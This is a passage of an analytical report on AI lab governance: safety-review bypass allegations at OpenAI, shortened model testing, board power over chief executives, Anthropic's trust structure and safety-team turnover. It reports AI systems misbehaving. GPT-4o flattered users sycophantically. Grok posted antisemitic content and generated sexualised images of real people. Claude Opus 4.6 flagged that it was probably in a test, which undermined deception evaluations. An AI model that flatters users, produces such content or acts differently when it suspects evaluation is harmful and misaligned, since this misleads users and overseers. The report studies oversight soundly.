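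Sutskever's evidence on the same matter is second-hand, so it isn't independent corroboration. His 52-page memo to the independent directors had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which refers to Murati, the OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon and the deployment safety board. In his sworn deposition of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman opposed a review, but later realised that he had only heard about it from others. Hagey's 2025 article is more useful because it reports that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having given that advice.

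Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, presented a stronger version of the story as a hypothetical. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Because he was giving an opinion on assumed facts, his answer is not evidence that Altman did any of this. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misstated the lawyers' advice, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Nobody has shown that the model caused any harm through lack of review.

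Altman mostly answered questions about his honesty by asking Molo to direct him to specific testimony, as Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). He told the jury that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI can also cite the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated his dismissal for the new board and concluded in 2024 that product safety concerns had not caused it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Toner's account. In an unsworn interview that Fortune (2024) reported, she accused him of withholding information from the board for years, sometimes lying to it, and giving it false information about the company's few formal safety processes.

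OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is often included in complaints about bypassed safety reviews, but it didn't necessarily bypass one. Zilis testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Failing to inform the directors was poor governance, but it would count as bypassing a review only if some rule gave them a say over product launches, and no witness seems to have identified one. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI's managers thought of it as a modest research preview.

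### Cutting the time for tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. In December 2023, before launching GPT-4o, a model that could also talk and listen, it published a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. The framework required testers to score each powerful model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. The framework set no minimum time for the tests.

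OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post, citing anonymous employees, reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that colleagues had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee said the company had basically failed at the process. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests took nine days and that staff worked 20 hours a day. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners on safety but admitted the launch had been stressful.

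According to the Wall Street Journal, a fuller analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's report on the model, published that August, rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other three risk areas as low. OpenAI's framework would still have allowed release with a medium score. So despite the rushed tests, OpenAI probably didn't release a model that its rules prohibited, but nobody could have been sure of that on launch day.

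In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, cutting months of planned testing to a week. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Even if the parents are right about the schedule, it is uncertain whether longer testing would have helped. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in very long conversations, and testers who used only short exchanges would have missed this even with seven more weeks.

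In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its latest models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model trained to reason through problems at length. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, noted in its published results on o3 that it had had relatively little time to test the model.

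The same month, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, saying it would handle it through its terms of use and monitoring. Persuasion was the area in which GPT-4o had raised the most concern. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. These decisions might reflect the normalisation of deviance, but competition explains some of them just as well, since Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring weeks before publishing its safety report.

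Testing times for 2026 models are mostly unknown, because developers publish hundreds of pages on what they tested but seldom say how many days the testers had. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, is a partial exception. Apollo Research, an outside group that checks models for deception, first got access in late January, less than two weeks before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment without many more experiments, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers had used the model to debug the software that tested it, partly because they were short of time. This suggests that short testing windows are common well beyond OpenAI, though it doesn't show that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, overrode anyone.

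Some developers do delay releases over safety concerns. OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason in September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What a shorter test misses

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, which testers would take four weeks to find on average. If the rate of discovery is constant, the chance of finding the flaw within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/4). That chance is 86% for eight weeks of testing and 22% for one week. It would be 27% for the nine days that GPT-4o's testers reportedly had.

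A constant rate means that a flaw that has survived five weeks of testing is as likely to turn up in the sixth week as it was in the first. In practice, the rate varies. Testers try the obvious attacks first, so they find more flaws in the first week than the formula predicts. Other flaws appear only after testers have learned how a model behaves or have built special tools, which makes the later weeks more valuable. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. With a one-week schedule, they would have gone undiscovered until after the release.

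Testers are less likely to find every flaw when a model has several. If it has three independent flaws of this kind, they find all three 65% of the time in eight weeks, but only about 1% of the time in one week. A developer that fixes one serious problem after a week of tests should therefore probably worry that others remain.

OpenAI's argument about automation amounts to a claim that its testing now finds flaws faster. That could be true, but to match eight weeks of the old testing in one week, the new methods would have to find flaws eight times as fast, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check this. Automation also works best on flaws that somebody has already thought of. If nobody is testing for a flaw, the rate of finding it is close to zero, and extra weeks make hardly any difference.

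### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It praised bad business ideas and, in exchanges users posted online, congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

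OpenAI described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. Users tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them, and the new signal weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check.

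OpenAI reviewed the update before launching it. Automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and so had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results. The company launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

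Like Boisjoly, the testers had already noticed the problem, so an extra month would not have helped them much. They lacked the power to stop the launch. The popularity figures were also a misleading defence, because a flattering model is likely to score well on them.

OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it is a self-report and does not name who made the final decision. Nothing public shows that Altman overruled the testers. The harm is also hard to measure. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, some of them in poor mental health, and OpenAI conceded that the model's flattery could encourage emotional dependence or risky acts. But the faulty version was in general use for only a few days, and people had complained of milder flattery before.

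### Changing Grok while people were using it

A company can change how a chatbot behaves without training a new model. It can instead edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question. An edit takes minutes and affects all users at once. Because the model itself stays the same, a review process designed for new models may not apply to the edit.

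xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI did have a rule for this, since prompt changes were supposed to pass a code review. It said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had circumvented that review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to watch the chatbot around the clock.

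xAI never named the person responsible. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the treatment of white farmers there, so many people suspected him. But no document or witness has publicly tied him to the change, and an employee hoping to please him might have made it unasked.

Musk's part in the July 2025 incident is better documented because he announced his intentions. In June he complained on X that Grok relied too much on mainstream media and asked users to send "politically incorrect" facts for its training. On 4 July he told users that Grok had improved significantly. Over the following days xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

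xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed a software change, active for about 16 hours, that had fed old instructions to the version of Grok on X. They told it to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and when those posts were extremist, it matched them. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. The promises that xAI had made in May evidently hadn't prevented this. Either the change escaped the new review or the reviewers saw it and didn't realise what it would do, and xAI has not said which.

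Grok's posts mostly harmed the people they insulted and xAI's reputation. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of the posts, which had also insulted President Erdoğan. On 9 July, a day after the Hitler posts, Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, and xAI released it without publishing a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this, though both companies had an interest in making a rival look bad. xAI published a safety report in August.

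The January 2026 incident did far more harm. Shortly before the new year, X had added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, and people used it to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk's company had sued the group in 2023 and lost, so neither side is neutral about the other. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X.

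It is not publicly known what review the editing feature went through before launch. xAI's safety framework, finally completed in August 2025, dealt mainly with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. An anonymous source told CNN that Musk had told staff at a meeting some weeks earlier that he was unhappy about the restrictions on Grok's image generator. He publicly responded to some of the early bikini pictures with laughing emojis. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said that day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He had earlier warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal material would face consequences.

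If CNN's source is right, Musk pressed for looser controls shortly before the lack of controls caused obvious harm. This would count as interference only if someone else at xAI had the authority to decide, and there is little sign that anyone did. TechCrunch reported that Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, although she called this a speculative opinion.

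### The case for letting executives decide

The ability to change live products without lengthy review allowed these mistakes, but it also let the companies correct them quickly. OpenAI added instructions to make the updated model less flattering within hours of deciding that the update had a problem, and xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the day of the Hitler posts. A rule requiring weeks of review for every change would have kept the bad versions running. Exempting changes that only restore an earlier version or add restrictions would avoid most of this delay, provided that somebody checks them afterwards.

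Reviewers can also be too cautious. They get blamed for approving something dangerous, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they delay a product. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator that was weak by current standards, because it feared people would use it for disinformation. It released the model in stages until November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

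Google's managers declined to release a chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built, partly because of safety concerns, and in 2021 the two men left to found Character.AI. Parents later sued Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had used its chatbots. Google's refusal kept the technology from the public for a while, but it also moved two of its leading developers to a start-up where fewer people could block a release.

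The most serious objection to long reviews is that most of them find nothing important. If one release in 20 has a serious flaw and the figures above hold, extending the tests from one week to eight catches an additional flaw in about 3% of releases, or one in 31. Catching each additional flaw therefore takes about 217 weeks of delay, spread over 31 releases. That much delay would be ridiculous for preventing a few days of flattery but very reasonable for preventing help with a biological weapon. It makes sense to give the longest tests to the models that could do the most damage, but somebody has to judge which those are before the tests are complete.

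An executive may be well placed to make that judgement, since reviewers don't normally have to weigh a launch against the company's survival. But the argument covers only decisions that an executive makes openly. If Murati's account is right, Altman told her that the lawyers had already settled whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, which gave her no reason to object. He could have argued instead that the change was too minor to need one, which might have been a sensible position.

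## How boards gain and lose control over a chief executive

A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him, so it should be able to stop him from skipping a safety review. But the chief executive knows more about the job than the board does and may want different things. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the board as the principal and the chief executive as its agent. In most companies the directors are in turn agents of the shareholders, who can watch the share price and vote directors out. In 2023, OpenAI's directors ran a charity whose declared beneficiary was humanity, which could not dismiss them for being too lenient or support them when they were strict.

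### What directors need

Directors need accurate information to oversee a chief executive, but most of what they get comes from the chief executive. They meet a few times a year and read papers that managers have written. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman in late 2022, but if Toner is right about the GPT-4 enhancements, they didn't know there was anything to object to.

Board members also need legal power. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, its founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, and they later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected their request. Members of a purely advisory panel may understand a model well and owe the chief executive nothing, but he can still release it over their objections.

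A board's independence is harder to judge from outside than its legal power, because a company's rules don't show which directors are friendly with the chief executive. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman all along. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

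Directors who have all of this can still lose control of a chief executive if dismissing him would do more harm than they are willing to accept. A chief executive who knows this can treat their objections as non-binding advice.

### The case against Altman

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors, so a dismissal needed five votes. Three directors left by July for unrelated reasons. Of the remaining six, Altman and Brockman were executives, Sutskever was chief scientist, and Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, were independent. A dismissal now needed four votes, and Sutskever and the three independent directors could supply them.

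Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause. Toner and McCauley also had complaints from their own dealings with him. For example, Toner has said that Altman didn't tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies.

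Sutskever had supported removing Toner from the board a few weeks before they voted together against Altman. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which Sutskever thought close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. Hagey reported that Altman, who also wanted Toner out, told Sutskever that McCauley agreed, and that McCauley denied having said so.

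The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots. She later testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

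The directors don't seem to have checked much of this material. The memo suggested colleagues they could talk to, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone did. He hadn't spoken to several of the people it named, and said it hadn't occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. One claim was that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman.

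Sutskever is still a fairly credible witness to his own part in the events, because he didn't go easy on Altman despite having financial reasons to. He owns a stake in OpenAI that has risen in value since he left, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees.

### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call at noon the next day.

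The four directors dismissed Altman on that call on Friday. They also removed Brockman, the chairman, from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Three senior researchers then resigned too. Fortune (2023) reported Murati's appointment and the board's explanation that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board gave no example. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

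On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. Lightcap told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, who disagreed with her, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, and he recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

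On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate. By then Murati was trying to bring him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter calling on the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. The signatories said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700, or over 90%, had signed by the end of the day. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

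The employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale hadn't closed, and Altman's removal put it in doubt. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence that they thought he had been honest with the board, which most of them had no way of knowing. Social pressure probably also mattered, since by Monday evening it would have been hard to refuse to sign.

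Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Altman's defence and the outside review

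In a 2025 essay, Altman described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. He has also said he should have handled his dispute with a director, evidently Toner, more gracefully.

Altman had a reasonable complaint about the procedure, whether or not the accusations were true. Four directors dismissed him without asking for his side, relying on a file he had never seen, much of which came from one colleague. Sutskever himself said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

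WilmerHale's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, supported part of this complaint. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and said the board hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

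The review's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is narrower than a finding that he told the truth. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded about particular accusations. The new directors who commissioned the review also got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. However, Sutskever, who spoke to the lawyers, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

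### A legal power too costly to use

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because most of what made OpenAI valuable could leave with him. The company might soon have had hardly any staff. Microsoft supplied its chips and also held a licence to its technology.

Suppose a director scores OpenAI's contribution to its mission at 60 out of 100 under the present chief executive, 80 under a better one and 10 if most of the staff leave. If p is the chance that a dismissal would make them leave, dismissing the chief executive is worthwhile only if 80(1 − p) + 10p is greater than 60, so p must be below about 29%. Few people would have put p that low after Monday's letter. The figures are invented, but they show how a director could be right to keep a chief executive despite being convinced that the company needed a new one.

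The decision depends a good deal on the value of 10 given to losing the company. A director who thought that loss no worse than Altman's continued leadership would replace the 10 with 60 or more, and would then go ahead however likely the staff were to leave. Toner's reported remark was close to that position. Nadella's offer made that position harder to defend. If the board did not reinstate Altman, OpenAI's work would now probably continue instead of ending, with the same people working under him at Microsoft, where the charity's directors would have no say.

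The directors might have fared better if they had warned Microsoft, explained themselves to staff, found a successor who wanted the job and waited until the share sale closed. But each warning would have given Altman time to organise, which Sutskever feared.

The staff may have been right to resist. They worked with Altman every day, while Toner and McCauley often attended board meetings remotely. Employees who can quit provide some protection against a board's mistakes. But this protection depends on what the employees want, and staff with a large share sale pending are unlikely to support a director who proposes giving up a profitable product for safety.

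### Who can remove a chief executive in 2026

| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Formally the board, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg and the managers he appoints |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Formally SpaceX's board, but probably not against Musk's wishes | Musk, with little sign of anyone who can refuse him |
| Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet; Alphabet's board can remove Pichai | Internal safety councils, subject to senior management |
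| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, whose members the OpenAI Foundation can replace | Management, or the Foundation's safety and security committee |
| Anthropic | The board, on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of seven seats | Management or the board |

In the simplest arrangement, a founder controls the board by holding most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, chairs its board and held about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. He owns only about 13% of the shares, but most of his carry ten votes each. In 2019, about 68% of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed. The directors can advise Zuckerberg or resign, but if they dismissed him, he could replace them with directors who would reinstate him.

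Founder control protects a company from impatient investors, and a founder who cared about safety could use it to delay a profitable model, but nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings. The article also reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June concentrated power with Musk.

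Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold just over half of the votes between them, but neither is chief executive, so they can remove Pichai without voting against themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a weaker position than any other leader in the table because he reports to Pichai. Google's safety framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case for a model with certain dangerous capabilities before its general release. Google employees sit on these bodies, and their managers ultimately answer to Pichai.

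### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation controls the new company, OpenAI Group, through a special right to appoint and remove its directors, which doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI had planned in 2024 to end the charity's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

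The boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members. The Foundation can in theory replace company directors who are too lenient with Altman, but most of its own directors would have to vote against themselves, and Altman sits on both boards. Kolter is the main exception. He sits on the Foundation's board and chairs its safety and security committee, but only observes meetings of the company's board. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board.

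OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power over releases than the old board did in practice. Under the company's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can therefore stop a model without dismissing anyone, which is far less disruptive than the directors' attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Altman was on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, but he left that September.

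The committee's power has limits. It depends on OpenAI's staff for most of its information, as the 2023 board did. The agreement refers to halting releases, so it is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from using a model internally. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release. The same investors and employees could object to an expensive delay, although they would find it harder to rally support for a launch date than for a popular chief executive.

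On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public but said a listing might be a while away, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives 2027 as the reported target. Two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY Mellon, joined the board in the summer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. They bring experience of running large regulated companies, which the 2023 board lacked, but a finance background doesn't equip them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

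### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. Anthropic says it designed the Trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

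Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes a special class of stock that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that this structure was in place when trading began on 19 November and that the Trust holds four of the seven board seats.

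The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected. If the other three directors supported him, all four of the Trust's directors would need to vote to remove him.

The Trust has not always had a majority on the board, because a vacancy can remove it without any change to the Trust's powers. According to a post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors on each side. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably couldn't have used this vote to save his own job, but he could have used it to settle a disagreement over a release.

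Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, so four of the seven could outvote Amodei. But the founders are a close group, and the seven alone could put Anthropic's board under most of the pressure that employees put on OpenAI's board in 2023. They have already left one employer together, quitting OpenAI to start Anthropic.

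The outcome is less certain if the founders and the Trust disagree. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's employees now have a formal share of the kind of power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

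KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's public descriptions of its structure don't explicitly give this committee the power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. The Trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but according to loops it could prevent them only through its directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board.

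The listing has changed how a dismissal would affect employees. Most existing shareholders can't sell freely for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. If the directors removed Amodei during this period and the share price fell, employees' shares would lose value while they were unable to sell most of them. They would be in a similar position to OpenAI's staff when a share sale was pending. Their position should improve once they can sell, so a cautious board has a reason to wait.

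Anthropic's directors could probably afford to hold back a model for a few months. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within a year. The listing raised another $81.3 billion. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which almost certainly requires new models.

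## What departures and reorganisations do to safety teams

Boards seldom dismiss a chief executive, but safety teams often change leaders. At OpenAI, several of these leaders have left or moved to other work since 2023, and the company has dissolved or reorganised most of the teams they led. A departure can weaken a safety team even if nobody intended it to and the successor is just as capable.

### What a team loses with its leader

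When a safety team's leader leaves, the most obvious loss is knowledge that nobody wrote down. The team has records of its test procedures and results, but not of which results looked odd or why it set a threshold where it did. A successor who doesn't know the reason for a threshold may well agree to loosen it.

A leader also protects the team's share of computing power. Safety researchers need it for their experiments and compete for it with product and research teams. The executives who allocate it will find it harder to refuse a co-founder than a newly promoted manager. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites one anonymous former senior employee who found it alarming that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to other research in July 2024. The former employee was alarmed because, in their opinion, Mądry had at one point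 been the only person in a safety role with real power.

Promises can also lapse when a leader leaves. Keeping a company's public commitment usually depends on one person who keeps pressing colleagues to honour it. If managers leave at a rate of 30% a year, each has only a 30% chance of still being there when a four-year promise falls due. The promise can then lapse without anyone deciding to break it, because the successor has other priorities and the colleagues who control the budget never made the promise themselves.

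Finally, a resignation can give the remaining staff reasons to leave. When a head of safety resigns, they may reasonably infer that she saw something worrying in meetings they don't attend. They could be wrong, since she may have left for better pay. But each departure also leaves them with fewer allies, which is a reason to go even if they infer nothing from it. Rosie Campbell, who later testified at the Musk trial, resigned from OpenAI in late 2024. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she was concerned about a shift in the company's culture since many important colleagues had left.

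### What studies of turnover have found

In ordinary workplaces, high turnover goes with slightly worse performance. Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw pooled 110 samples in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013) and found a correlation of −0.15. At that level, if two organisations were picked at random, the one with lower turnover would perform better about 55% of the time. The correlation was also −0.15 for resignations alone, but only −0.01 for dismissals of individual employees, so losing staff whom managers want to leave seems to do little harm.

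Julie Hancock and colleagues found an even weaker link in another meta-analysis published that year, *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*. Their average correlation across 48 samples was −0.03, so of two organisations, the one with lower turnover would perform better about 51% of the time.

These averages are a poor guide to AI safety teams. Many of the studies measured sales, profits or customer service, which suffer soon after experienced staff leave. A safety team that has become worse at finding flaws may look fine for years. The correlations also don't show whether the departures or the poor performance came first, because people leave organisations that are already doing badly.

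Sudden deaths avoid that last problem because a laboratory's decline doesn't cause them. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. A later study by Azoulay and others found that after an eminent scientist died, researchers who had not worked with that scientist began publishing more in the same field. Losing a leader may therefore hurt close colleagues while making room for people with different ideas, which would be an improvement if the leader had backed the wrong method.

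In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman used 48 months of data from the stores of a large American retail chain to study what limits the damage from turnover. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did a good deal of harm at stores where managers were lax about the company's prescribed procedures, but no measurable harm where managers followed them strictly.

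Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. Some safety testing is like this. A new employee can put a standard set of questions about dangerous pathogens to a model if the team has written good instructions and its managers enforce them. Strict procedures help much less in noticing a failure that nobody has seen before. OpenAI had a review process for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, but no test for flattery. Turnover probably does the most harm to the search for new kinds of failure, where the damage is also hardest to measure.

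### How many people know the job

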